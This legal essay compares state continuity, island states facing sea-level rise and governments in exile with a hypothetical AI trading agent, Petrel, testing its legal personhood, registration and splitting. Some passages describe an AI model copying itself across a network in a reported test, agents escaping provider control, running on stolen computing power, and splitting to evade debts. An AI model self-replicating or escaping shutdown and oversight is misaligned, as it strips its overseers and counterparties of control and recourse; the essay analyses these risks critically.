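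Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that agents already have goals of their own. These goals come first from training data, feedback meant to instil values, and practice on tasks with checkable answers, and then from the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent encounters as it works. Nobody plans the resulting goals or fully knows what they are. The user nominally controls the agent and could review every step, but in practice most users step in only if they dislike the outcome. If this is right, Petrel is almost the reverse of a puppet state. Manchukuo was formally independent, but its ministries took direction. Petrel has no formal independence, but it runs nearly all of its own business.

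Petrel could get more independence by moving to an openly available model on hardware that no provider controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the AI company Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the break-in step trivial. Nobody could shut down an agent that spread like this from one central point, but its independence would be unlawful in origin, like Rhodesia's. Governments are unlikely to welcome even a lawful version, because AI companies keep the ability to correct and shut down their systems partly for safety, and an agent would have to escape that control to pass the test for statehood.

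### Controlled persons within one country

Companies do not have to pass such a test. A parent company can own all the shares in a subsidiary, appoint and dismiss its directors and set its budget, and the subsidiary is still a separate legal person. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) the English Court of Appeal refused to treat an English asbestos company as present in the United States through its subsidiaries there, even though the group had arranged its structure to keep liability away from the parent. Courts can disregard the separation, or "pierce the corporate veil", when someone uses it for fraud or injustice, as Chesterman notes, but control alone is not enough.

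The difference makes sense because legal systems can tax a subsidiary and its parent, inspect their books and dissolve them, while no authority has that kind of power over states. Those systems can therefore treat a controlled entity as separate and deal with abuses later. If formal independence were always enough for statehood, a powerful country could create as many friendly states as it liked, each with a vote at the UN.

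The independence test therefore rules out sovereign status for an agent like Petrel, but it does not rule out legal personality under one country's law. A legislature could incorporate Petrel despite the AI company's control over its model. Chesterman worries that if legislatures did this, developers would build autonomy into a system and then disclaim responsibility for what it did. Independence may be a weaker requirement for sovereign entities that are not states, since the Order of Malta's religious ties to the Pope have not stopped governments from exchanging ambassadors with it.

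### When a changed state is still the same state

A legal status is of little use unless people can tell who has it from one year to the next. A state that remains the same state after a major change keeps its treaties, debts, embassies and UN seat. A different state that takes over the territory is a successor, and has to join international organisations as a new member. When Bangladesh broke away in 1971, Pakistan lost more than half of its people but remained the same state, while Bangladesh applied to the UN as a new one. A revolution does not turn a state into a different one either. In 1918 the Soviet government repudiated the tsar's foreign debts, and the creditor governments answered that a change of regime did not release Russia from them.

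These cases rest on a presumption that an established state continues to exist, and island states may come to rely on it. The presumption does not explain what makes a state the same state over time. Krystyna Marek tried to explain this in *Identity and Continuity of States in Public International Law* (1954). Because a state's territory, population and government can all change, she argued that a state is the same if it has the same international rights and duties before and after such a change. By this test, Pakistan was still Pakistan because the treaties it had signed still bound it as the original signatory.

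Crawford objected that Marek's test works backwards, because one has to identify an entity before one can say which rights it has. The objection seems right to the extent that the test cannot decide a disputed case, since the two sides will disagree about the rights as well. Her account is more useful for explaining what is at stake, since people argue about a state's identity mostly to settle who owes its debts and who gets its seat in international organizations. Craven, in *The Problem of State Succession and the Identity of States*, finds the rules still in doubt, and blames lawyers' neglect of the conceptual problems rather than a shortage of examples.

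On 21 December 1991, eleven Soviet republics declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. The same day, they supported Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General three days later, and no state objected. Taken literally, the position was incoherent, because Russia could hardly be the same state as one that no longer existed. It succeeded because everyone with a stake in it accepted it.

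Serbia and Montenegro formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia in April 1992 and claimed that it continued the old Yugoslavia, but the other former republics denied this. In September the Security Council found that the old state had ceased to exist and that the new federation could not take over its membership, and the General Assembly told the federation to apply. It refused to apply until after Slobodan Milošević fell from power, and joined as a new member in November 2000.

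Confusion over the federation's UN membership led to odd results at the International Court of Justice. In 2004 the Court dismissed the federation's case against NATO countries over the 1999 bombing because the federation had not been a UN member when it sued. But in 2007 the Court decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, because it had already ruled in 1996 that it had jurisdiction and would not reopen that ruling.

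Size does not fully explain the contrast. Russia had about three quarters of Soviet territory and half the population, while Serbia and Montenegro had about two fifths of Yugoslavia's land and slightly more than two fifths of its people. The clearest difference is that the other Soviet republics agreed to Russia's claim, whereas the other Yugoslav republics opposed Serbia's, some of them while fighting a war. So a state's identity may depend on acceptance even more than its existence does.

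### Petrel copied, upgraded and split

Under present law none of this matters much for Petrel, because the engineer is almost certainly the party to its contracts. Suppose instead that Portugal has made Petrel a legal person.

If the AI company retires the old model and Petrel switches to the new one but keeps its memory, order book and wallet, the nearest parallel is a revolution, which changes a state's government without ending the state. Petrel would still owe its suppliers what it owed them the day before, because otherwise an agent could escape its debts by upgrading its model.

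Copies are also manageable so long as they work together. Forty copies that share one wallet and one set of orders are like the consulates of a single country. Arbel and colleagues offer a reason for treating them as one, using imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If the twins do not care about each other, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But the law has to treat them as one if each is content as long as either succeeds, because punishing only one then achieves little. By the same reasoning, a fine on one copy of Petrel will not deter the other thirty-nine unless it reaches the money they share.

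The hard case is an agent that splits in two. Petrel has ordered five hundred presser feet from a workshop in Turkey and paid half the price. Something goes wrong during a move from Ireland to Singapore, and both versions keep running. Both remember the order and hold the keys to the wallet, but over the next week they drift apart because the Irish one still has the old model. One tells the workshop to ship the only box of parts to Toronto, and the other tells it to ship the same box to Nairobi.

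Nothing about the two versions makes one of them the original. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) contains a theorem that two copies with separate physical histories after the split are two distinct bearers of liability, even if their information was identical when the copy was made. The theorem applies only if each copy meets the paper's conditions for bearing liability at all. That may be a sensible way to count them, but the workshop still needs to know where to send the box and whom to bill for the other half.

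The versions could agree that one of them continues Petrel, as the Soviet republics did with Russia, and the other would start with nothing or with whatever the first gave it. Or neither would continue Petrel, and they would divide what it had. In 2001 the Yugoslav successors agreed to split the old state's foreign financial assets by percentage, with 38 per cent going to Serbia and Montenegro. Both approaches depend on agreement, which took the Yugoslav successors nine years.

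Company law has a better rule for the creditor. When a company in the European Union divides itself, it must publish terms that allocate its assets and liabilities among the companies that replace it. If the terms leave out a debt and don't make clear who should bear it, all of the new companies are liable for it together. This rule would let the workshop claim the second payment from either version of Petrel, and would remove the temptation to split to escape a debt. For the box of parts, a legislature could borrow the French rule that paying an apparent creditor in good faith discharges the debt. The workshop could then ship to whichever version asked first, and the two Petrels would have to settle the matter between themselves.

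### Identity by registration

Companies rarely have this problem because a register settles who they are. A British company gets a number when it is registered, and it keeps that number and its identity even if its name, directors, owners and line of business all change. Two companies with the same directors, address and purpose are still two legal persons because they have separate entries. If a court restores a company that the registrar has struck off, the law treats it as if it had never been gone. The nearest equivalent for states is the list of UN members, but that list does not decide which entities are states. Switzerland was a state for decades before it joined in 2002.

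Blycha and colleagues survey several proposals to register AI agents. Kevin Werbach proposes a scheme with three levels, modelled on company law. The first gives an agent a unique identifier. The second records its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, in return for some legal protection. The third adds a bond to pay claims and a procedure for disputes. Avishka Wickramaratna proposes "registered AI entities", which need not be legal persons and act within limits on spending, borrowing and delegation. The European Union already requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to enter them in a database, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents fall outside it. They promote their own registry scheme, in which each agent is an object tied to an identified person and each sub-agent is listed beneath its parent.

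After the split, a register would at least let the workshop check which version was registered. If there were one entry, for the Singapore version, the Irish one would be an unregistered copy with no authority to order anything. Copying would still be a problem, because an agent usually proves that it matches its entry by presenting a digital key, and software can copy keys. If the key were copied too, both Petrels would look registered. Either someone outside the agent must be able to cancel the old key and issue a new one to a single version, or the key must be stored in hardware from which it cannot be copied, as Blycha and colleagues suggest for devices such as drones and vehicles.

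Arbel and colleagues want registration to do more than this. Identifying the human behind an agent's actions gives the agent what they call "thin" identity. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals, which the law can usefully penalize. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which acts in law only when one of its AI managers uses its digital certificate. They argue that the managers will need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, and so will share control only with systems that have the same goals. They expect A-corps that choose badly to lose their resources and fail, so that over time the entry in the register would match a real agent.

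That might happen in the long run, since a similar pressure disciplines some firms, but it assumes that an agent's fortunes are tied to its A-corp's. If the Irish Petrel can empty the wallet and carry on elsewhere, the A-corp's failure does it little harm. Blycha and colleagues make a related point about agents that copy themselves outside any register. Honest counterparties can refuse to deal with them, but that protection weakens with every unregistered agent already in use, and it doesn't work against an agent that runs on stolen computing power and doesn't need to buy anything.

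## Island states: keeping statehood after the land is lost

No state has yet lost all its land to the sea. *On the Continuity of Submerged Island States* (Schilling, 2025) names the Marshall Islands, Kiribati, Tuvalu and the Maldives as most likely to be first. People would probably have to leave long before the last island was submerged, because rising seas also make the soil and well water salty. If the Montevideo criteria decided whether an existing state survives, such a country would then stop being a state. Its citizens could become stateless, and it would lose its UN seat and its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and the seabed. *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise* (Stefan Anderson, 2026) reports that Kiribati spans 3.5 million square kilometres of ocean and that only 0.02 per cent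 of its area is land.

### Becoming a state and remaining one

International lawyers apply a lower standard to existing states than to new ones. Under the presumption of continuity, other governments treat an established state as still existing, even after great changes, unless someone shows that it has ended. Somalia had no effective central government for more than a decade after 1991 but remained a UN member throughout. Green and Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *State Continuity, Self-Determination and Sea-Level Rise*, add the examples of Yemen, Libya, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, and infer that a state needs very little control to survive. The governments that spent the Second World War in London are further evidence, because their states continued to exist while most of their people were in another country.

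The law asks more of a new state than of an existing one for a practical reason. A new state acquires rights against everybody else, so it is fair to ask it to prove first that it qualifies. Others already rely on an existing state's treaties, debts, borders and ties to its citizens. If a civil war could end the state, all of these ties would lapse when the government fell and might revive a year later, and an invader could cancel a country's rights by wrecking it. Company law makes a similar distinction. Nobody can register a British company without a director, but a company whose only director dies still exists and owes its debts.

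The *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025), from the UN's International Law Commission, notes that the Montevideo criteria for statehood do not settle whether a state survives the loss of its land.

Still, the weakness of these precedents is that the losses were partial or looked temporary. Somalia's land and most of its people stayed where they were. Schilling reports that governments and scholars almost unanimously support what he calls the "austere view", that a state without habitable land is extinct. On this view, the law may treat what a state has lost as still existing only while there is a realistic chance of restoring it. Judge Peter Tomka of the International Court of Justice raised much the same doubt in 2025.

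Green and Wewerinke-Singh reply that people learn only afterwards which losses were temporary, and that engineers may be able to rebuild islands. That is not very reassuring when the UN Secretary-General's report describes sea-level rise so far as "essentially irreversible on human timescales". Their better example is Somaliland, which has governed itself separately from Somalia since 1991 and shows no sign of rejoining it, although nearly all governments still treat it as Somali territory. So a legal status can outlast a loss of control that looks permanent. But Somalia has kept most of its land, and no precedent covers a state that has lost all its land.

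### From a regional declaration to the General Assembly

Island governments therefore tried to get the rule stated expressly. Jean-Baptiste Dudant, who assisted one of the study group's co-chairs, describes in *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) how they pursued this through the Commission. Once the Commission reports to the General Assembly, governments that might have ignored a few small countries have to take a position. The Commission's first paper on the subject, in 2022, suggested only that a strong presumption of continuing statehood "should be considered".

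The leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum took a much firmer position on 9 November 2023, declaring that international law presumes continued statehood and "does not contemplate its demise" from sea-level rise. The Forum's members include Australia and New Zealand, the countries most likely to take in displaced islanders. Green and Wewerinke-Singh explain that a regional custom can bind the states that take part in it without binding other states.

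Australia and Tuvalu signed the Falepili Union treaty in November 2023. Under Article 2, Australia recognises that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite sea-level rise. The treaty, in force since August 2024, is the only one of the main texts on the subject that is legally binding, and it binds only those two countries. It also lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle in Australia. More than 8,000 people, counting family members, entered the first ballot, which is most of the country's population. At 280 a year, more than a quarter of the population could leave within ten years, so the treaty may speed up the loss of Tuvalu's resident population even though it protects the country's statehood.

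In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with anyone else. Under Anzilotti's test, Tuvalu remains independent despite this obligation.

The Alliance of Small Island States went further than the Forum in September 2024. As Galvão Teles and Comar point out, its leaders declared that an island state's sovereignty will cease only if its population freely chooses another form of self-determination. Under that wording, continuity is no longer a presumption that facts could rebut.

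The Commission's study group, which finished its work in May 2025, found strong support among states for continued statehood and concluded that nobody may deprive the affected populations of it without their consent. Dudant reads this as a shift from presuming continuity to treating it as settled. The United Kingdom had objected that many governments were undecided and that the group should keep existing law separate from proposals for new law.

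On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave the opinion on states' climate obligations that the General Assembly had requested. The request did not mention statehood, but thirty-three states and seven international organisations raised it. The Court gave its own view in one sentence, in paragraph 363 of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It wrote that an established state would "not necessarily" lose its statehood through "the disappearance of one of its constituent elements".

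The General Assembly went further in May 2026, adopting a resolution that "affirms the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise" by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Kingdom voted in favour but said the resolution only reflected the Court's opinion and did not develop it. Leaders approved the UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise without objection on 24 September 2026, and the Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 12 October. In paragraph 21, governments returned to the Court's formula about a state losing one element of statehood. They also affirmed a "presumption in favour of continued statehood", including UN membership.

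The Declaration is not binding either. Its main strength is that nobody opposed it, not even the United States, which had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. But its wording is more cautious than that of the island leaders in 2024 or the Assembly in May, because it states a presumption, which can in principle be rebutted, though there is no agreement on what evidence would be enough.

### One element or two

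The island states had asked the Court about a state that loses all its territory and whose population is displaced, but the judges addressed only the loss of one element of statehood. Green and Wewerinke-Singh call that answer uncontroversial, even trite, since everyone already accepted that a state survives when its government loses control. They add that it does not cover a state that has lost both its territory and its population. Judge Bogdan Aurescu, a former co-chair of the Commission's study group, acknowledged this gap in his separate opinion.

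In *Statehood in the Climate Crisis* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Zana Syla and Avidan Kent set out two readings of the Court's sentence. On the narrow reading, the Court restated the ordinary presumption, while on the broad one it extended the presumption to submerged states. The context supports the broad reading, because the sentence comes straight after the island states' argument and refers to an element disappearing, not merely changing. But the sentence doesn't mention sea-level rise, and two judges complained that the Court should have been clearer. The narrow reading seems safer, because a court that meant to separate statehood from land for the first time would probably have given reasons.

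The narrow reading would be little help to Tuvalu, because a state that loses all its land loses its resident population too. Syla and Kent think such a state would in effect lose all four Montevideo elements, because it would have hardly anything left to govern and little capacity for foreign relations.

Lawyers for an island state can answer this in two ways. They can count its population by nationality instead of residence, so that a Tuvaluan in Brisbane still counts. They can also argue that its territory includes its sea. The Court held that states need not redraw their published maritime boundaries as coasts retreat, and in paragraph 20 of the Declaration governments affirmed that states can keep those boundaries. Green and Wewerinke-Singh use both arguments and cite two older cases in support. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted limited evidence of Danish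 control over Eastern Greenland because the land was inhospitable and hardly anyone else had claimed it. In 1975 its successor accepted that Western Sahara, where nomadic peoples lived, was not ownerless.

The nationality argument is the stronger of the two. A coastal state has full sovereignty only over its territorial sea, which extends twelve nautical miles from the coast. In the much larger exclusive economic zone, it has rights to resources, but other states keep their freedom of navigation. Traditionally, all these rights derive from sovereignty over the adjacent land. No court has yet held that a state can have maritime zones without land.

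### Three possible outcomes

The international lawyers Allen and Prost distinguish three possible outcomes for a state that has lost its land. The first is extinction, with its people becoming citizens of other countries or stateless. The second is survival by continued recognition, in which other governments go on treating it as a state although it no longer meets the criteria for statehood. The third is deterritorialised statehood, in which international law comes to accept that a state can exist without territory. Supporters of this outcome often cite the Order of Malta as a model.

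Continued recognition is the easiest to bring about, because governments need only carry on as before, but it is also fragile. Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971 and most of its embassies afterwards because other governments changed their minds, although its government still controlled the island. Green and Wewerinke-Singh try to address this weakness by separating first recognition from continued recognition. A government may choose, within legal limits, whether to recognise a new state, but they argue that it must not later withdraw recognition because of sea-level rise unless the people concerned have chosen to dissolve their state. Governments have not generally accepted such a duty.

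Schilling proposes a version of deterritorialised statehood. Drawing on the legal theorist Felix Somló, he defines a state by its law and its population, not its territory. A submerged state would then be a "peripheral case" of a state, with its government and some of its people living in a host country that had invited them. He acknowledges that the population must live somewhere and that the government needs a seat on somebody's land. The host could therefore put considerable pressure on the guest state, so the treaty between them would have to protect the guest's independence.

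The new texts leave the outcome open. The Falepili treaty commits only one country to continued recognition. The Declaration is compatible with either form of survival and, because it contains only a presumption of continued statehood, does not entirely rule out extinction.

### Reasons for continuity

In *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Matthias Nouvet thinks the Declaration may strengthen the case for the rule on statehood, but objects that it gives no ground for the presumption. Dudant makes a related point about the May resolution: governments agreed on the result but not on the legal means of reaching it. Vagueness may have made unanimity possible, since governments that disagree about reasons can still accept the same sentence. But the reasons determine how far a rule extends. The study group listed about a dozen reasons, most of which come down to stability,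 self-determination or justice.

One argument for continuity is legal stability, because continuity keeps treaties, borders and debts in place. The study group warned that reopening settled maritime boundaries would cause new disputes, and that other countries could gain fishing rights from the state losing its land. Judge Aurescu thought the Court should have named stability as a legal basis for the presumption. Stability is a strong reason not to let a state end abruptly, but a weaker one for keeping it in existence for centuries without land, because an orderly handover of its debts and sea zones would also be stable.

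Alex Green and Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh start from self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political, economic and cultural future. They regard it as a peremptory norm, so lawyers should interpret every other rule, including the rules on continuity, consistently with it. A people that loses its state loses political independence, territory, control of its natural resources and its place in international bodies. Until a rule change in 2001, for example, Taiwan's representatives could only observe at the commission that manages southern bluefin tuna. A people without a state may also lose access to climate funding, because the decisions on loss and damage at the UN's 2022 climate conference provide for "developing countries" and not for peoples.

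A people may still give up its state, as East Germany did in 1990 when it joined West Germany. Green and Wewerinke-Singh accept this. They reject some governments' argument that a state's actual circumstances are irrelevant to its survival, because it would allow a state to exist with no people at all, which they consider absurd. Judge Tomka objected that self-determination and territorial integrity both presuppose a territory. The history of colonial peoples supports him, since they exercised self-determination on particular pieces of land, but a diaspora that elects a government and collectively spends its fishing income is also making decisions about its future.

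Small island states have contributed least to climate change, the study group noted, and will suffer disproportionately from it. Aurescu, and more obliquely Judge Dalveer Bhandari, suggested that continuing to recognize them as states could serve as restitution, the remedy that returns a victim to its position before a wrongful act. The Court held that a state commits a wrongful act when it breaches its climate obligations. But only wrongdoers owe restitution, and many countries have emitted very little. Schilling doubts that causing sea-level rise is the kind of grave violation that lets a state continue in law after it has ceased to exist in fact.

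Each ground would give a different rule. The answers in this table are inferences, since no court has ruled on them.

| Ground | Who must go on recognising the state | What could end the state | Would it protect an island that a volcano had destroyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal stability | States that rely on the existing order | An orderly settlement of its treaties, debts and sea zones | Yes, for as long as others relied on it |
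| Self-determination | All states | The free choice of its people, or the end of the people as a group | Yes |
| Injustice | States whose wrongful emissions contributed | Full reparation in some other form | No |

In the Declaration, governments left out the human cause of sea-level rise and only encouraged cooperation, which the Court had found to be a legal duty. Injustice is therefore the hardest ground for continued statehood to read into the Declaration. Self-determination fits the Pacific practice best, but it also depends most on the state representing human beings.

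### A registered agent that loses its servers

Whichever ground is right, continuity protects a status that already exists. Petrel has no such status, so the presumption does not help it, and ten more years of steady trading would not change that. Even on Green and Wewerinke-Singh's view, a government that has never recognised an AI agent as a person would not break any rule of continuity by refusing to do so.

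Suppose instead that Portugal has registered Petrel as a legal person on condition that it has a human representative, a deposit to pay claims and a named hosting provider. The engineer, its representative, dies. A month later the provider closes the unpaid account, and Petrel stops running. It now fails two of the three conditions. If that ended its legal personhood at once, the Turkish workshop still waiting for the second half of its payment would have no debtor to pursue.

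Stability is a good reason for the legal person to survive at this point, as a company survives its director, but only for the sake of the workshop and Petrel's other creditors. An official could pay them from the deposit, and from the wallet if anyone could find the keys, and then close Petrel's entry in the register. After that, stability would give no reason to keep Petrel in existence. States need a stronger presumption of continued existence partly because no authority can wind them up. Domestic law can provide a procedure for winding up a registered agent, so a short grace period would provide most of the protection needed.

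In 2024, island leaders adopted a rule that a state ends only if its people choose to end it. Legislators would be unwise to copy this rule for AI agents, because an agent could then be permanently shut down only with its own consent.

The argument from injustice applies to AI agents in a limited form. If a competitor broke into Petrel's servers and deleted its files so that the registration lapsed, a court could order the registrar to restore the entry and the competitor to pay for rebuilding the agent from a backup. The court should also stop the competitor from keeping Petrel's customers, for much the same reason that the study group did not want other countries to gain the fish of a state losing its land to the sea. If Petrel were not registered, the injury and the claim would be the engineer's. An AI company that retired Petrel's model after giving the notice in its licence would not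 wrong anyone.

### Could AI systems be a people?

Self-determination would help AI systems much more than the other grounds, because it protects a status indefinitely and against every government. It belongs to peoples, and international law has no agreed definition of a people. Green and Wewerinke-Singh count the populations of states and colonies, minorities and Indigenous peoples as peoples. Experts convened by UNESCO in 1989 described a people as a group of human beings who share features such as a history, a language, a culture or an economic life, and who see themselves as a people. AI systems do not fit that description. The experts were not thinking about machines, though, so the purpose of the right matters more than their wording.

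The right protects a group's identity and its interest in governing itself. In Green's account, a state is valuable because it gives individuals something to act on together, including by disagreeing about it. Forty copies of Petrel lack this, because they share a wallet and an aim and are in effect one agent.

A thousand agents with different owners and different models would be a better candidate. If they had traded with one another for years and had worked out their own way of settling disputes and a shorthand that people found hard to follow, they would have a common economic life and arguably a language. It would still be unclear whether self-government was good for any of them, because that depends on whether an AI system has interests of its own, which nobody can yet test.

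A nation of AI systems would also be easy to manufacture. Anyone with enough computing power could add fifty thousand members the week before a referendum and train them to vote for independence. Schools and newspapers partly manufacture human nations too, but they do it slowly, and people can refuse. The Lytton commission could judge whether Manchuria had a genuine independence movement, but investigators would struggle to tell a genuine movement among AI systems from a trained one.

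Even if AI systems counted as a people, that would not be enough for statehood. Most minorities and Indigenous peoples exercise self-determination within existing states, and the presumption of continuity helps only peoples that already have a state. AI systems could at most ask a government for autonomy, and would still need an initial grant of legal status.

AI systems are more likely to matter here as caretakers. Schilling cites Jenny Grote Stoutenburg's view that other countries would be unlikely to declare an island state nonexistent while it had a government and a few caretakers on the island. If the last Tuvaluans left, an AI system might stay behind to maintain the sea wall, watch the fishing grounds and sell licences to foreign fleets. That would serve stability, since the fleets would still have someone to deal with. The argument from self-determination would rest on the Tuvaluans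 in Brisbane and Auckland for whom the system worked, and the system would add nothing to it. In 2022 Tuvalu's government announced a plan for a "digital nation" that would let the country keep functioning as a state online. But if the emigrants' great-grandchildren no longer thought of themselves as Tuvaluans, then on Green and Wewerinke-Singh's account the state would no longer exist, even if the AI system kept working.

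## Governments in exile: authority without control

If Tuvalu's government has to move to Brisbane, someone there will need the power to sign treaties and sell fishing licences for Tuvalu. The presumption of continuity can establish that the state still exists, but not who may act for it. Governments in exile have faced this problem since at least the First World War.

### The state and its government

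A state is a legal person, and its government is the group of people who act for it, much as directors act for a company. Talmon (1999), in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, follows most legal writers in calling an exile government the state's "representative organ", which has no international personality of its own. When a government borrows money, the state owes the debt, and the tsar's creditors relied on this principle to seek repayment from the Soviet government.

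Whoever effectively controls a country usually counts as its government. Exiles lack that control, so their claim to be the government needs another basis. The claim matters because a recognised exile government can bind the state by treaty, spend its money abroad, protect its citizens and represent it in court. It can also consent to a foreign army attacking whoever holds the capital. Talmon counted about 75 groups that had claimed to be governments in exile since 1914, 41 of which won recognition from at least one state.

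### When an exile government qualifies

Talmon derives four conditions for a government in exile from state practice. There must be a state to represent, the exiles must be representative of its people, they must be independent, and the government in control at home must owe its position to a breach of international law.

Albania did not meet the first condition in 1943. Britain hoped to restore Albania after the war but did not consider that an Albanian state existed at the time, so a Foreign Office brief concluded that the question of recognising an Albanian government in exile did not arise.

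Whether a government in exile has to prove that it represents its people depends on whether it held power before going into exile. If a foreign invasion drives out a sitting government, other states presume that it still represents its people, even if nobody elected it. The Emir of Kuwait had dissolved parliament in 1986 and ruled by decree, but he kept his recognition when Iraq invaded in 1990. A group that forms abroad has to prove its support. In 1945 the United States refused to recognise the Korean Provisional Government in China because it had never administered any part of Korea and could not show a following there. The presumption can protect very bad governments. After Vietnam overthrew Pol Pot in 1979, most states continued to recognise his government, although more than a million people had died under it. Talmon argues that such a government should lose its claim along with its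 territory, but he presents this as a proposal, not existing law.

A government in exile needs much less independence than Crawford required of a new state of doubtful origin. The Czechoslovak government in London qualified even though it lived on British credit and needed Treasury approval for every mission it sent abroad. Marshal Pétain's French government, at Sigmaringen in Germany in the last months of the war, failed to qualify because it was a puppet of its host.

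The fourth condition keeps foreign governments out of domestic quarrels. Without it, they could recognise exiles to try to reverse revolutions they disliked. In 1701 Louis XIV recognised the son of the deposed James II as king, and England treated this as one of its grounds for war. On Talmon's account, other states may continue to recognise an ousted government after an invasion, but not after an ordinary coup. In the 1990s several governments nevertheless continued to recognise the elected presidents of Haiti and Sierra Leone after coups, which Talmon considered unlawful in principle. *Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments* cites the military takeover in Myanmar and the Taliban's return to Kabul, both in 2021, as evidence that the law is still obscure.

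Exiles live on another state's land, but Talmon treats the host's consent as a practical need rather than a fifth condition. Britain withdrew recognition from the Polish government in London on 5 July 1945 and ended its diplomatic privileges, but tolerated the Poles throughout. That October, 24 states still had relations with the exiled government, and the Vatican kept them until 1958. A host that expelled its exiles would make their work much harder, but it would not decide who represented their state.

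### London, 1940 to 1945

Eight governments that had fled the Axis signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942, alongside the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Some still governed territory; Belgium, for example, had the Congo. Poland and Czechoslovakia controlled none, but their signatures counted equally. In September 1944 the exiled governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed in London to form a customs union, which took effect in 1948 and grew into Benelux.

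The exiled governments also made laws for their citizens abroad. The Dutch government called up Dutchmen living in Britain, and in *In re Amand* (1941) an English court upheld the call-up of one who objected. Parliament allowed the exiled governments to discipline their own troops on British soil and to set up courts for their merchant seamen.

Norway's government in exile had the most resources, because about a thousand Norwegian merchant ships were outside German reach. Shortly before leaving the country, the government requisitioned the ships by decree, and it then ran them from London and New York as a single fleet. The collaborationist authorities in Oslo ordered the ships home or to neutral ports, but the captains ignored the order. In *Lorentzen v Lydden* (1942), an English judge relied on the decree to let a Norwegian official sue an English firm for money it owed a Norwegian shipowner.

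Recognition did not settle every dispute about property. In May 1940 the Dutch government in London decreed that the Dutch state now owned the assets that people in the occupied Netherlands held abroad, to keep them from the Germans. New York's highest court gave effect to the decree in 1942 for securities held there. In 1951 an English judge refused to do so for gold that a Dutch bank had kept in London, because a foreign government cannot normally transfer property located in England by decree. Both courts accepted that the government in London was the Dutch government, but they disagreed about how far any government's laws reach.

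### The Baltic legations, 1940 to 1991

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them in August. None of the three had a government in exile that the major Western powers recognised, and only a handful of their diplomats continued to represent them. The United States refused to accept the annexation and continued to treat the Latvian and Lithuanian legations in Washington and the Estonian consulate in New York as the missions of existing states. It froze the three countries' money and let the diplomats use it to cover their running costs. The diplomats issued passports and looked after their citizens' interests for 51 years. Ernst Jaakson, who had headed the Estonian consulate since 1965, became Estonia's ambassador in 1991.

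American courts followed the executive. In *The Maret* (1944), a federal appeals court refused to give effect to a Soviet decree nationalising an Estonian ship. Britain was less steadfast. In 1967 it sold gold that the Baltic states had deposited in London and used the proceeds to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. It compensated the Baltic states only after they regained independence.

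These diplomats are the hardest case for the view that a representative must have someone to take instructions from. For half a century they accepted no government in Tallinn, Riga or Vilnius, so none could instruct them. But they did much less than the governments in London had. They protected what already existed and did not try to conscript anyone or negotiate a customs union.

### Kuwait, 1990 and 1991

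Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and announced its annexation six days later. The Emir's government moved to the Saudi town of Taif. The Security Council declared the annexation void and told states to protect the assets of the legitimate government. The United States and Britain had already frozen Kuwait's money to keep it from Iraq, and they then let the exiled government use it. The government supported Kuwaitis stranded abroad and later paid about 16 billion dollars towards the American costs of the war.

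The most important act of Kuwait's exiled government was to ask for military help. In November the UN Security Council authorised states "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" to use force, while that government was still in a Saudi hotel. The Council also had the UN Secretary-General take custody of a copy of Kuwait's population register, certified by the exiles, because Iraq was trying to change who lived in Kuwait. According to Talmon, the exiles also tried to strengthen their claim to represent Kuwaitis. In October they brought together more than a thousand Kuwaitis in Jeddah, including opposition figures. Those attending affirmed their loyalty in return for a reported promise to restore the constitution.

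### Venezuela's gold

Juan Guaidó claimed Venezuela's presidency from inside the country in January 2019, but like a government in exile, he did not control the state. Nicolás Maduro held the ministries and the army. Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president that February, and the dispute extended to gold, then worth about 1.95 billion dollars, that Venezuela's central bank kept at the Bank of England. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, each man had appointed a board that claimed the sole right to give instructions for the central bank.

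In *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"*, decided on 20 December 2021, the UK Supreme Court treated Guaidó as Venezuela's head of state because the British government had recognised him, without considering who ran the country. Under the "one voice" principle, English courts accept the government's statement on who is a foreign head of state. The law firm Linklaters, in *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board*, explains that the Court also barred English judges from examining whether Guaidó's appointments to the central bank's board were lawful in Venezuela. Maduro's side was left with one argument, that Venezuela's own supreme court had struck the appointments down. Prager (2023) reports in *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 30 June 2023 by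 declining to recognise the Venezuelan rulings, so the people who ran the central bank in Caracas could not move its gold.

Talmon's conditions don't fit this case well. Maduro had not come to power through an invasion, so on Talmon's 1999 account Britain should have stayed out of a domestic dispute. Governments have become more willing to judge each other's legitimacy since the Cold War, as the European Society of International Law notes in *National and International Legitimacy of Governments*.

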